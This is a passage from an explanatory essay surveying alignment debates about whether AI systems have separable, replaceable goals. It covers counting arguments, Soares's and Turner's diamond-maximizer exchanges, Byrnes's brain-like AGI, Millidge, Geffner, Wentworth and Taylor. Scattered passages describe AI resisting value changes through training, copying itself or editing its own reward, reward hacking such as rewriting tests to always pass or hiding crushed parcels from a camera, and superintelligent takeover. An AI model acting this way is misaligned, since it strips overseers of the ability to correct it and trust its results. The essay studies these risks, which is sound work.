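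On that point, Carlsmith appealed to ordinary human behaviour. When he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, he has in mind both the goal and how the ticket will help him reach it. An account of goals that cannot accommodate this is incomplete. A reply from the essay's side to a different commenter said the essay was not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. This concession narrows the dispute considerably. If an AI can represent a goal and plan for it as people do, scheming is possible whether or not anyone could neatly replace the goal.

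The dispute continued in 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compared the count of goals to a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random line across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose two random points on the edge, 1/2 if we choose a random distance from the centre along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose a random midpoint. "Random" has no definite meaning until we know how the line was drawn, and the same is true of a "random" superintelligence.

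A commenter replied that if AIXI's value-function slot were filled with random strings of bits, with shorter strings given more weight, the odds against getting any particular human concern would be enormous. The post's author answered that AIXI is only one way to think about intelligent networks, and gave an example from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA strands that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet animals that intelligent often have legs because natural selection favoured them. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favours harmless goals in the same way. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post's author thinks that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers really train AI.

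### What the critique refutes if it succeeds

If the critique succeeds, the fact that most possible goals are bad does not show that training will probably produce a bad one. If the critics are also right about goal slots, there is no general reason to assume that someone could change a learned system's goal and leave its abilities intact.

This criticism doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, because a designer could build an agent with a given goal even if SGD would never produce one. It does weaken the much stronger view that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation in the AIs people build. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* separates this view from Bostrom's.

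The failure of an argument for scheming also does not make scheming improbable. Belrose and Pope put the probability that it will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". To support that estimate, they need the positive evidence about training, which is the thinnest part of their essay. The critique also does not weaken the view, defended by Nate Soares among others, that a learned system can be dangerous without any goal slot.

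These critics object only to treating a learned system's goal as a separate part that could just as easily have been anything else. They make no claim about moral truth, unlike moral realists who reject the orthogonality thesis because they think enough intelligence would lead an agent to good goals.

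## The view that learned systems are dangerous without a goal slot

Nate Soares agrees with the critics that a learned system will probably have no goal slot, and he thinks this makes the problem worse. In early 2023 he was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He had long said that most of the alignment problem lies in aiming a powerful mind at anything at all, and that deciding what to aim it at is the smaller part. Some people took this to mean that any practical AI will be neatly organized around one objective, and that the challenge is to fill its goal slot before it gets filled by chance. In MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), Soares denies that he meant this.

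### A tangle that sorts itself out

Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" of makeshift mechanisms, with no separate goal for them to serve. The eventual behaviour of such a mind will depend on how it reflects on itself and resolves conflicts among its parts. Its structure resembles Loosemore's swarm of simple units, but Loosemore expected that structure to keep an AI sensible, whereas Soares thinks it makes the AI's later behaviour very hard to predict.

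He separately predicts that by the time an AI is fully superintelligent, it will have removed most of these conflicts and will behave as if it has one particular goal. He also guesses, less confidently, that the goal will be cleanly separated from the rest of its design. By then this goal slot would not help anyone, because the AI would not let people change it. Bostrom's 2003 paperclip maker would protect its goal in the same way.

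An AI could be dangerous while it is still a mess inside. Soares thinks people can reasonably describe such an AI as pursuing an objective if it can find actions that force the future into a narrow range of outcomes. For example, a very capable warehouse robot with one drive to keep its battery full and another to finish its deliveries might take control of the building's power supply, although no part of it contains the goal "control the building".

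Soares says the post clarifies his views without arguing for them. One may doubt that a mix of odd drives must go wrong. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, which replies to Yudkowsky and Soares, compares such drives to the way computers classify images. An image classifier can make mistakes that no person would make and still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those it learned from. An AI with alien motives might likewise keep behaving safely in new situations. The essay still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this if the AI is smarter than people and has a chance to take power. A classifier's occasional mistakes are tolerable because people can usually correct them afterwards, but people may be unable to correct a mistake by such an AI.

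### The diamond maximizer

A reader of Soares's post objected that people can already point powerful systems at a target, such as winning at chess. Another replied that a chess program stays on target because it knows only about chess. It would be much harder to build an AI that understands the whole world, can act in all sorts of situations, and consistently cares only about chess.

Soares illustrates the difficulty with a problem from Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015). The task is to write a program that would make about as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an impossibly large but finite computer, so computing power is no obstacle. Yudkowsky chose diamond because physics allows a sharp definition, so nobody has to define something like happiness. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the utility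 of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

Even this definition needed a correction. A reader quoted it as requiring bonds to exactly three other carbon atoms and asked whether the number should be four. Carbon atoms bonded to only three others form graphite, the soft material in pencils.

Several problems remain even with the right number in place. The program runs on a physical computer inside the world it is changing, so it must take into account that damage to the computer would stop the work. If it rewrites itself or builds helpers, the new versions and the helpers must also have the goal of making diamond. It must also find diamond in whatever theory of physics it adopts, which may not use atoms as basic objects. Yudkowsky calls this last problem ontology identification. He thinks it would probably be the main difficulty left if the program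 ran outside the world and didn't have to reason about itself. Christiano doubted that making diamonds would be much easier than the task people really care about.

When Soares describes the problem, people sometimes respond with a training scheme that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He thinks this misses the point, which is to learn how to organize a mind around something like a goal slot. He believes that requires mastering how minds work, which people are very unlikely to do if they just try to build a mind by whatever method succeeds.

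Soares's emphasis differs somewhat from Yudkowsky's. Researchers can already write down agents with a place for a utility function if they assume unlimited computing power, and the 2015 page is largely about how to make that function refer to real diamonds. Soares is more concerned with whether a real AI would have such a place. One reader, who had thought the problem was about diamonds in particular, noted this difference in a comment under his post.

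Another participant in these discussions thought that language models had made the problem easier. A model trained on human writing has information about diamond's crystal structure, optical properties and price, which should be enough to find the concept in any other description of the world. To provide a goal slot, this participant proposed a practical approximation to AIXI, built in the style of symbolic AI, that would use a language model as a tool. The proposal addresses much of the worry about concepts, though an AI can have the concept of a diamond without having a goal that involves diamonds. But it provides the slot that learned systems lack by returning to a planner that has one, and nobody has shown that a general intelligence built that way would work.

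### Whether reflection produces one goal

Soares's argument depends on the tangle resolving itself in a way that people cannot control. He also posted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all* (2023), where the commenter PabloAMC asked why this would happen. Humans are the only general intelligence we know well, and they seem to remain uncertain about what they want.

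Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, replied with the example of an AI that wants to make water and then learns there are two kinds, light water with ordinary hydrogen and heavy water with deuterium. Part of the AI might want one kind and part the other, so that it keeps undoing its own work. Or it might decide it wanted heavy water all along, or put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light. Bensinger took Soares to be saying only that very capable agents tend to stop undoing their own work.

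Bensinger also imagines an AI controlled by one sub-agent on Mondays and Tuesdays, which makes heavy water, and by another on the other five days, which makes light water. Suppose that in a day either can make ten tonnes of its own kind or destroy ten tonnes of the other, and that each spends half its time on sabotage. In a typical week the AI ends up with no heavy water and 15 tonnes of light water. Without sabotage, it would make 20 tonnes of heavy water and 50 of light. Both sub-agents would do better, so they have a reason to merge into one agent with a compromise goal, unless one of them sees a chance to disable the other first.

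This is a good argument against permanent sabotage, but it doesn't show that the resulting goal will be simple or that the AI will store it in one place. If any stable compromise counts as a "particular goal", many complicated but orderly mixtures of motives will qualify. PabloAMC added that goals refer to abstractions, such as "human" and "happy", whose meaning may keep changing as an agent learns. An AI that wants whatever its makers meant may never have a final version of its goal.

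Byrnes commented under Soares's post that he could not predict the outcome at all. If an AI's mechanisms mostly push towards some goal X and it then reflects on itself, he saw no strong reason to expect that it would end up pursuing X or that it would not. He also doubted that a stable superintelligence must have a particular goal, even when judged only by its behaviour. He thought this uncertainty counted against near-certainty of disaster, but also meant that nobody had a strong reason to trust a plan that depends on the AI still pursuing X.

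Soares answered that it depends on how the mechanisms came to push towards X. If ordinary training caused this, he thought the AI would quite probably stop pursuing X once it had reorganized itself. He said one could perhaps be 90% confident in such a claim, but hardly 99.9%. His estimate of the chance of disaster is high because he sees many separate ways for things to go wrong.

Turner, who later attacked counting arguments, has given the most detailed story in which X survives. His imagined AI has already learned about the world from large amounts of data and from human demonstrations. Trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other objects put in their place, so that it responds to diamonds and not to everything shiny. The tasks grow harder, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving increasingly difficult mazes, and each ends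 near a diamond. When the AI becomes able to foresee how further training will change it, it notices that caring less about diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, and it acts to prevent this. (In the story it also kills everyone. Turner allows this because the exercise tests only whether trainers could aim an AI at something.)

Soares doubts nearly every stage. He argues that tasks hard enough to produce general intelligence would also reward drives that have nothing to do with diamonds, and that the AI might come to value glitter, or being near diamonds, instead of the existence of diamonds. He also thinks small differences could greatly change the outcome of reflection. For example, people may strongly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet the unease may prevail when they reflect. Turner replies that if a drive already governs most of the AI's decisions, the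 AI would reject any plan that satisfied that drive less. This is a good reply if the same drive also governs the AI's reflection. A participant in the exchange suggested that drives to learn or to gain power might have more influence over reflection, because they would be closely tied to the planning it uses.

Turner does not claim that his AI would *maximize* diamonds. He thinks getting an AI to settle on maximizing a single quantity would be extremely hard, and that MIRI should not have chosen this as a research problem. Another commenter thought the outcome would depend on how much the AI values simplicity when it works out what it wants. If it valued simplicity strongly, an AI whose various drives mostly produced diamonds might become a pure diamond maximizer. Otherwise, it might adopt a complicated utility function in which diamonds are one item among many. Byrnes doubted that designers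 could simply choose whether to include this preference for simplicity, since it would also be a product of training.

### Temporary and permanent goals

A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that "goal slot" can mean two things. One is a place that holds whatever subgoal an agent is working on now. A walking robot's slot might briefly hold "left foot forward", so that the parts controlling each leg don't conflict. The commenter expected AIs to have something like this because it is a natural way to coordinate many parts. The other is a place at the top of the whole system for a goal that never changes, whatever happens at lower levels. The commenter thought this design rarely works and didn't expect AIs to have it while people could still influence their goals.

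A system could keep adding subgoals to a slot without having any permanent goal above them. This is easy to miss in STRIPS, which keeps final goals and subgoals in one list. The blogger nostalgebraist has asked more generally why an AI should have a fixed goal that all its reasoning serves. A person playing chess searches hard for winning moves, then stops and cooks dinner. The skill depends on being able to take up the aim of winning, but it would be no weaker if the player didn't rank chess and dinner by how much they contribute to one final goal.

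The usual answer is that an AI's drives conflict, and those aimed at the long-term future will prevail because controlling what the AI does later furthers them most. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated. He distinguishes preferences about how the world ends up from preferences about anything else, including how one behaves along the way. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend has a preference of the second kind, and may use all their intelligence to satisfy it. Byrnes thinks defenders of the usual answer often picture such preferences as rules that an AI follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes.

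Byrnes expects any superintelligence to have some preferences about how the world ends up, and he thinks these are enough to make it dangerous. The mathematician John von Neumann, like everyone, cared about many things besides outcomes. Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast von Neumanns could still stop anyone from ever building a rival AI. On this view, an AI could take control without first reducing its drives to one goal.

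### The argument from selection

The writer lumpenspace argues that reflection and competition would push an AI in one direction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it and that an intelligent paperclip maximizer could exist. But it draws on the philosopher Nick Land to argue that we shouldn't expect a self-improving AI to keep a narrow goal it happened to pick up in training.

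The main argument is that keeping a fixed goal takes extra work. A paperclip maximizer has to preserve its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and must keep translating between that understanding and a human category of bent wire. Rivals that value intelligence and freedom of action for their own sake don't have to do this. Over a long competition, lumpenspace expects these rivals to win, and so expects useful means to become ends. The post's example is human beings, whose evolved drives for exploration and status have led to rockets and particle physics.

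The amount of extra work is a guess, however, and the post doesn't measure or model it. It may be tiny compared with everything else a superintelligence would have to work out. Competition also doesn't always favour intelligence. One commenter gave the example of ants, which do extremely well because they suit their surroundings, and suggested that swarms of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might outcompete very clever ones. Another noted that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, including endless kinds of mathematics to pursue, so "more intelligence" hardly determines a single future.

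According to the post, the strongest objection to its argument is that an AI with a narrow goal might gain control of everything before competition could weed it out. lumpenspace replies that keeping control would still demand ever more intelligence. That seems right, but the AI could develop that intelligence as a means of pursuing the same goal.

A longer dispute followed over whether anyone holds the view the post attacks. One critic said he had no idea where the view came from. Writers on alignment have long discussed how a change in an AI's understanding of the world could disrupt its goals. He said even the strong form of the orthogonality thesis concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. He called it trivially false that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition, and said the thesis does not claim this.

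He is right about the thesis, and Soares shows that not everyone who worries about AI expects it to keep the goal it was trained on. But some readers do hold something close to the view being criticized. In a small poll that a participant quoted, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals. The disagreement with Soares is narrower than the title suggests, because both Soares and lumpenspace expect reflection to change what an AI wants, and neither expects people and AIs to coexist peacefully. Lumpenspace thinks the change has a predictable direction.

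### A reward function that designers still write

The kind of AI that Byrnes expects would have a slot of sorts. He calls it "brain-like AGI", meaning a future AI that can invent science and technology from scratch by the same sort of algorithms as the human brain. He thinks it will resemble MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go without being given the rules, more than it resembles a language model. It would have four main parts:

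- a world model, which the AI learns from experience;
- a reward function, which programmers write in code and which scores what has just happened;
- a value function, which the AI learns from those scores and uses to judge how good a plan is;
- a planner, which proposes plans and picks those that the value function rates highly.

Byrnes thinks such an AI could learn any number of facts about people without sharing their aims. In his example, someone watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that people who join the queue get ice cream, but this is a reason to join only for someone who already wants some. Byrnes agrees with Hume on this point. He thinks a language model is different because its first stage of training turns what people wrote directly into what the model does, and human-like desires come with the behaviour. A brain-like AI would get its desires from its rewards.

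Byrnes says that the program will have an empty space marked "reward function", and that nobody knows what to put there so that the AI won't try to kill everyone. A programmer could replace the reward function without changing the world model, much as a STRIPS user replaces the goal line. But the planner compares plans using the value function, which learning has shaped to approximate the reward, rather than the reward function itself.

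Suppose a robot has learned to take parcels to room C, so that its value function gives 1 to "parcel in C" and 0 to "parcel in A". A programmer then changes the reward function to give 1 for A and 0 for C. At first the robot behaves as before. If each delivery moves the relevant value a tenth of the way towards the reward received, the value of C falls to 0.9 after one delivery, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. It never quite reaches 0, so a robot that always chooses the higher value will never try A and never receive the new reward. The robot has to explore sometimes for the new reward to change its goal.

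In practice, Byrnes expects continual learning to correct most gaps of this kind, because the AI gets a new score as soon as it acts. He names two exceptions. In one, the AI deliberately avoids an experience that would change its desires, as a person may refuse an addictive drug. In the other, it takes an irreversible step, such as sending a copy of itself elsewhere or editing its own reward function, before learning can correct it.

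The reward function may also be wrong from the start. One program learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose, and an AI that earns points when its code passes tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Byrnes thinks any reward based only on outward behaviour has a deeper fault, because it cannot distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught". If the robot loses points whenever a camera records a crushed parcel, it can avoid the penalty by handling parcels gently or by hiding the crushed ones.

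Even so, Byrnes is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, who often compares AI training to human evolution. Evolution produced people's innate drives, and those drives, together with experience, produced what each person wants. Byrnes expects programmers to choose the innate drives directly, which leaves one uncertain step instead of two. He believes the human genome builds in compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. A main aim of his research is to find out what those lines are.

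## What it costs to keep goals separate from knowledge

In the example of Byrnes's brain-like design, the robot kept delivering to room C after a programmer changed its reward, because its learned values still reflected the old reward. A planner that worked out each delivery from scratch would have switched at once. But planning from scratch takes time and computing power, so engineers often prefer systems that store what they have learned about one goal. Whether capable AIs will have replaceable goals depends partly on whether the flexibility is worth the extra time and computing power.

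### Orthogonality in design and at runtime

Beren Millidge argues in *orthogonality is expensive* that full flexibility is usually too costly. He distinguishes two claims:

- **Orthogonality in design.** For every goal, someone could build an AI that pursues it.
- **Orthogonality at runtime.** Someone could build one AI that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs.

The second claim implies the first, since an AI that can pursue every goal is an example for each of them, but the reverse doesn't hold, because each goal might need its own machine. Millidge's argument is only about runtime. He originally explained this in a footnote, and one reader, who thought the orthogonality thesis was mainly about design, found the post confusing until he reached it. Millidge then moved the footnote into the main text and wondered whether "well factoredness" would be a better name for his subject.

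Another reader pointed out that the usual orthogonality thesis is the claim about design, so Millidge's argument doesn't refute it. A clever industrial control system could be dangerous even if nobody could combine its parts with those of another system. Millidge's argument does count against arguments that depend on a general planner with a replaceable goal, such as Armstrong's argument from the oracle.

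### What a stored policy gives up

Millidge describes a fully separated system as having a world model that predicts the results of actions, a reward function that scores those results, and a planner that searches for the plan with the best score. Engineers could replace any one part and keep the others. STRIPS has much the same layout, with a goal test in place of the reward function.

Many learning systems learn a policy directly instead of using a planner. In the three rooms, a policy for "parcel in C" has 12 entries, one for each state, and the robot looks up what to do. A planner stores the 30 transitions and has to search them. With the robot in A and the parcel in B, a search outward from that state lists all six states reachable within three actions before it finds one that passes the goal test.

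The policy is faster, but most of it is useless for a different goal. Each row below represents three entries, one for each of the robot's possible positions.

| Where the parcel is | Policy for "parcel in C" | Policy for "parcel in A" |
|---|---|---|
| On the floor of A | go to A, pick it up | stop |
| On the floor of B | go to B, pick it up | go to B, pick it up |
| On the floor of C | stop | go to C, pick it up |
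| In the robot's grip | go to C, drop it | go to A, drop it |

Only the three entries for a parcel in B are right for both goals. If a customer now wants the parcel delivered to A, a robot with the old policy will correctly fetch it from B but then take it to C instead.

Separate policies for all 4,095 goals would need 4,095 × 12 = 49,140 entries. The robot could use far fewer by storing, for each of the 144 ordered pairs of states, the number of actions from one to the other and the first action on the way. Given any goal, it would find the nearest state that satisfies the goal and take the first action towards it. But this table grows with the square of the number of states. With ten parcels, a single policy would have about three million entries and the table of pairs nearly ten trillion, while the descriptions of moving, picking up and dropping would hardly change.

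A system trained for one goal can also fail to learn things that other goals require. The parcel's position doesn't matter for the goal "robot in C", so three entries are enough, and a system trained only on that goal might never learn to notice parcels. Millidge's example is early deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to act from rewards alone. The network learns only what matters about the world for the reward it was trained on, and it can't recover the rest when the reward changes.

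How much this matters depends on how often the goal changes. Suppose that learning a policy takes as much computing as 1,000 searches. A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day to the same room will save that much computing in 20 days. If the robot gets an entirely new goal every morning, learning a new policy each day will take more computing than searching.

Millidge therefore expects most systems to lie somewhere between full separation and full mixing, as he thinks humans and today's neural networks do. He says the future depends on how steep the trade-off is at the ability level of the first general AIs. If generality requires giving up little at that level, a few general systems may handle most tasks, but if it requires giving up a lot, there may be a great many specialized ones. He gives reasons to expect a trade-off but does not measure its size.

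One reader suggested that large models trained on human data already have a limited form of runtime orthogonality, since they can take up almost any goal a person might plausibly have. Another concluded, more worryingly, that if the goals closest to a system's training are the easiest to give it, a system trained on long competitive games will take easily to seeking power, just as one trained for friendly conversation will take easily to friendly aims.

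### Solvers and learners

In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) describes the same trade-off as a difference between two kinds of program, solvers and learners. Both compute a function f that gives an answer f(x) for each problem x. A solver works out f(x) from a model of the problem when someone asks for it. A learner derives f from data or experience and stores it, so that it can answer quickly later. Planners are solvers, and learners produce trained policies.

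Geffner compares two programs that play Atari video games about equally well. DQN, a deep Q-learning program, needs a lot of training but then plays very fast. IW(1), a planner, needs no training but takes about half a second per move. It tries out moves in a simulation of the game, so it still needs a model, though nobody has to describe the actions in logic.

IW(1) avoids most of the work of a blind search. It explores outward from the present state but keeps a new state only if it makes some fact true for the first time. The number of states it expands therefore grows in proportion to the number of facts. In the three-room example, this rule discards a state the delivery needs. By the time the robot could be in C holding the parcel, the search has already reached one state with the robot in C and another with the robot holding the parcel. It therefore discards the combined state and never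 finds the delivery.

A variant called IW(2) keeps a state if some *pair* of facts is true there for the first time, and it does find the delivery. With ten parcels there are 840 possible pairs, so IW(2) would keep at most 840 of the three million states while looking for a way to deliver one parcel. According to Geffner, IW(2) solves most standard planning test problems when the goal is a single fact. Researchers have had to extend the method for goals that combine many facts.

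These results weaken the claim that a planner must be hopelessly slow unless it specializes in one goal. Some goals may still take more computation than others, and the results come from problems that people had already described in suitable terms. Geffner stresses that planning problems of this kind are intractable in the worst case. He thinks general intelligence needs both solvers and learners, because deliberate reasoning is too slow without quick guidance, and stored experience fails in situations that are too new.

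AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, combines learning and planning. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search guided by the network finds better moves. The network then learns from the result of the search. Geffner describes this as learning by imitation with a planner as the teacher.

The example also shows that changing a goal can require a lot of retraining even when the goal can be replaced in the code. A programmer could change the rules so that the player who gets checkmated wins. The search procedure would run as before, but the network would still guide it towards checkmating the opponent. Much of the program's skill is in the network, which would have to relearn most of it.

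### Storing predictions instead of actions

Some systems store predictions of where their current policy will take them. They can then evaluate that policy under a new set of rewards without learning more about the world. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced this method, called the successor representation, and illustrated it with a navigation task.

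For each pair of states, the system learns how often it can expect to be in the second state after starting in the first. Later visits count for less, so a visit t steps ahead counts γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of each state is then the sum of all future rewards, discounted in the same way:

V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + … = MR, where M = (I − γP)⁻¹

R lists the reward for being in each state, and V lists the resulting values. P contains the probability of going from each state to each other state *under the current policy*, and I is the identity matrix. M holds the predictions. *Reward Bases* notes that once M is stored, computing the new values after any change in R is trivial.

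Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot follows its policy for "parcel in C", starting in A with the parcel in B. The row of M for that starting state has five nonzero entries.

| State | Expected discounted visits |
|---|---|
| Robot in A, parcel in B | 1 |
| Robot and parcel in B | 0.9 |
| Robot in B, holding the parcel | 0.81 |
| Robot in C, holding the parcel | 0.729 |
| Robot and parcel in C | 6.561 |

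The last number is large because the robot stays there, which gives 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + … = 6.561. If each step with the parcel in C earns 1, the starting state has a value of 6.561. If the owner then decides that each step spent carrying the parcel earns −1, the robot can immediately compute the new value as 6.561 − 0.81 − 0.729 = 5.022.

Suppose the owner wants the parcel in A instead. The same row of M gives the starting state a value of 0, because the old policy never leaves the parcel in A. That value is correct for the old policy, but delivering the parcel to A would also take four actions and would earn the robot 6.561. M doesn't show this. Looking one action ahead from the starting state doesn't help either, because the robot would follow the old policy after that action, so every option would still be worth 0.

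The robot could keep a second matrix for a policy that delivers to A. After the reward changed, it would compute the value of both policies and follow the better one. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) surveys several ways to combine stored policies like this. (Its version of M starts counting at the next state, which changes the numbers but not the reasoning.) Each extra policy adds 144 entries, and the robot can still choose only among policies it has predictions for, or small improvements on them.

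Carvalho and colleagues point out that storing a prediction for every pair of states is impractical in a large world. One remedy is to describe states by a limited number of features and predict how much of each feature the policy will produce. The system can then evaluate any reward that depends on those features. But its goals are still limited by its vocabulary, so a robot with no feature for damage can't respond to a new penalty for crushed parcels.

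The successor representation also adapts poorly when the world changes. Carvalho and colleagues describe it as a compiled form of the transition matrix that discards the individual transitions. If someone locks the door between B and C, a planner can delete eight of its 30 transitions and find the way round through A. The robot that has only M can't identify which predictions depended on the door.

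People seem to have a similar weakness. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, experiments by Momennejad and colleagues showed that people have trouble revising their choices when the transitions or the best policy change, as the theory predicts for this kind of system. This fits Millidge's view that humans are partly flexible.

### Whether training favours a general planner

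Alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that training might produce a planner even if nobody designed one. Stored habits take up less room than a planner when a system has only one task, but when it has many, one planner might take up less room than all the habits it would replace.

He uses "general-purpose search" to mean a process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for achieving it. He gives the example of a man who, within a couple of years, had to settle neighbours' complaints at a party, ship books abroad in time for Christmas, moderate online debates and find housing for 13 people at two days' notice. The man did most of these jobs only once, so he can't have learned a separate policy for each.

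Critics of keeping goals separate from knowledge often picture a system that makes up whole plans and throws away the bad ones, which would be far too slow. Wentworth replies that people plan by attending to the tightest constraints. Someone with a full calendar who needs to go shopping first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near where they will be. This shortcut depends much more on the person's circumstances than on the goal, since it works equally well for planning a workout or a trip to the cinema.

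There are also general methods for inventing shortcuts. One is to solve an easier version of the problem and use the answer as a guide. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, a rough indication of which way to explore.

Planning programs can already estimate how many actions a goal will take, for any goal they can express. A common method, which Geffner describes, is to calculate the estimate as if facts that become true stay true. Suppose the robot starts in A with the parcel in B, and the goal is "parcel in C and robot in A". The real plan takes five actions, including the return to A. In the simplified version, "robot in A" stays true throughout, so the estimate is four. The program derives this estimate from the action descriptions and the goal line, so nobody has to write a rule for this goal. This answers part of private_messaging's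 objection that a good planner's competence may consist of shortcuts suited to particular goals.

Wentworth adds two reasons why training might find such a search. First, planning is recursive. Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle includes planning a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination, so a search that accepts different goals can handle its own subproblems. Second, he argues that training tends to favour compact solutions because they leave more of a network's internal numbers free to vary, so more settings of the network produce them.

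The ten-parcel example shows why compactness might matter. A table for one goal has three million entries, whereas three action descriptions and a search procedure fit on a page and work for a vast number of goals. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, added that real environments keep producing problems that are new to a system and that no stored answer will fit.

Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, accepted much of this but rejected the argument from compactness. He said that large networks' ability to generalize is usually explained by training keeping their internal numbers small, which isn't the same as keeping the description of the solution short. If most of the numbers in a model such as GPT-3 were free to vary, he would expect engineers to be able to shrink it by a factor of 10 to 100, but in 2022 they managed only about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied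 that a solution would be much easier to find even if only half the directions were free, and that the free directions need not correspond to single numbers that an engineer could delete. He also had some unfinished mathematics suggesting that small numbers and short descriptions go together.

In 2024, Wentworth used the compactness argument in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay against counting arguments. He agreed that they had refuted a common version, but said that a better version would show that goal slots arise for the same reason that networks generalize. One of them replied that the argument was confused, and asked for a rigorous definition of "search" and a reason to think that search is compact in the relevant sense. Wentworth conceded that nobody could yet give either. He also doubted, with low confidence, that an internal general-purpose search would be the compact solution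 in the networks of the time, and he expected most of the danger to come from different designs.

He did not accept that training a whole network for one task must mix its parts together, because evolution shaped whole organisms at once and they still ended up with distinct organs. The essay's author thought the concept of a module too vague to settle anything. The example does show that a system can be shaped as a whole and still have distinct parts. But organisms also faced pressures that networks in training don't, so the example can't show that a network will separate its goal from its knowledge.

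Even if the compactness argument succeeds, it mainly supports a separate slot for *temporary* goals, such as reaching Sacramento. The system's choice of one trip over another could still come from a tangle of learned habits.

### When the planner exploits the reward

Separating a goal from the rest of a system also causes a problem if nobody can write the goal down. Millidge makes this point about the paperclip maximizer. If its utility function scored the machine's observations, paperclips would count only while in view, and the machine might spend its time looking at them. If the function scored the machine's internal picture of the world, the ontology identification problem would arise, as it does for the diamond maximizer.

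Millidge concludes that any such system will have to learn its reward function from examples. The learned function, called a reward model, estimates how good an outcome is and will contain errors. A planner looks for plans with high scores, so it tends to find plans that the model overrates.

Suppose a million plans are all equally good and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The model will overrate the winning plan by about 1.5 on average if the planner compares 10 plans, and by about 4.9 if it compares all of them. The larger search doesn't find a better plan, but it makes the overestimate much larger. The hospital program that Belrose and Pope imagined would go wrong in this way.

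Millidge notes that getting the reward right is harder for planners than for stored policies, because a planner needs scores for situations that have never happened. A system that learns only from experience needs accurate rewards only for the situations it encounters. So a designer who keeps the goal separate to gain flexibility also needs a reward model that stays accurate for every situation the search can reach.

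Millidge takes some comfort from this, because he expects a reward model built like the rest of the system to generalize about as well as its other abilities do. A planner that optimizes too hard against the reward model would then choose incoherent actions based on noise, which would limit how effectively the system could pursue a bad goal. A reader objected that a broken utility function is still a utility function, so an agent that maximizes it will consistently pursue something bizarre.

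Which of them is right depends on the model's error. If the high scores fall on plans that have nothing in common, the behaviour may well look incoherent. But if the model has learned to give high scores to pictures of delivered parcels, the planner has the clear and achievable aim of controlling the camera.

Engineers can still replace a learned reward model by training another one on different examples and connecting it to the same planner. Connecting it is the hard part, because the reward model takes the world model's internal states as input. If further learning changes what those states represent, the engineers will have to train the reward model again.

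### Beliefs and values in limited agents

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, doubts that the beliefs and values of real agents separate cleanly. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She argues for an "obliqueness thesis", that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without completely determining them.

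One of her arguments is that limited computing power prevents any agent from calculating expected utilities exactly in a complicated world. Real agents have to approximate, and intelligence consists largely in doing this well. The two terms in the formula therefore show only how an agent with unlimited computing power would be organized. This is a fair criticism of arguments that infer the separation from the notation, but a limited agent such as STRIPS can also keep its goals separate from its knowledge.

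Another argument is that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking only at its choices. Suppose two robots choose between a short route and a long one without knowing whether a door on the short route is open.

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the door is open | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Utility of the short route if the door is open | 4 | 2 |
| Utility of the short route if it is shut | 0 | 0 |
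| Utility of the long route if the door is open | 1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of the long route if it is shut | 2 | 2 |
| Expected utility of the short route | 2 | 4/3 |
| Expected utility of the long route | 1.5 | 1 |

Robot 2 gives twice the odds that Robot 1 does to the door being open, but cares half as much about what happens when it is. These differences cancel out, so both robots take the short route. They would still make the same choice as each other after seeing the same new evidence about the door. An observer who only sees their behavior can't tell which beliefs and values either robot has.

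Taylor thinks that if this is possible for ideal agents, it is probably possible for limited ones too, and she doubts that values can be independent of intelligence when beliefs are not. She considers this argument weaker than her argument from limited computing power. It rules out identifying a separate goal from behaviour alone, but it doesn't rule out a goal slot, because someone who opened the two robots might find the probabilities in one file and the utilities in another.

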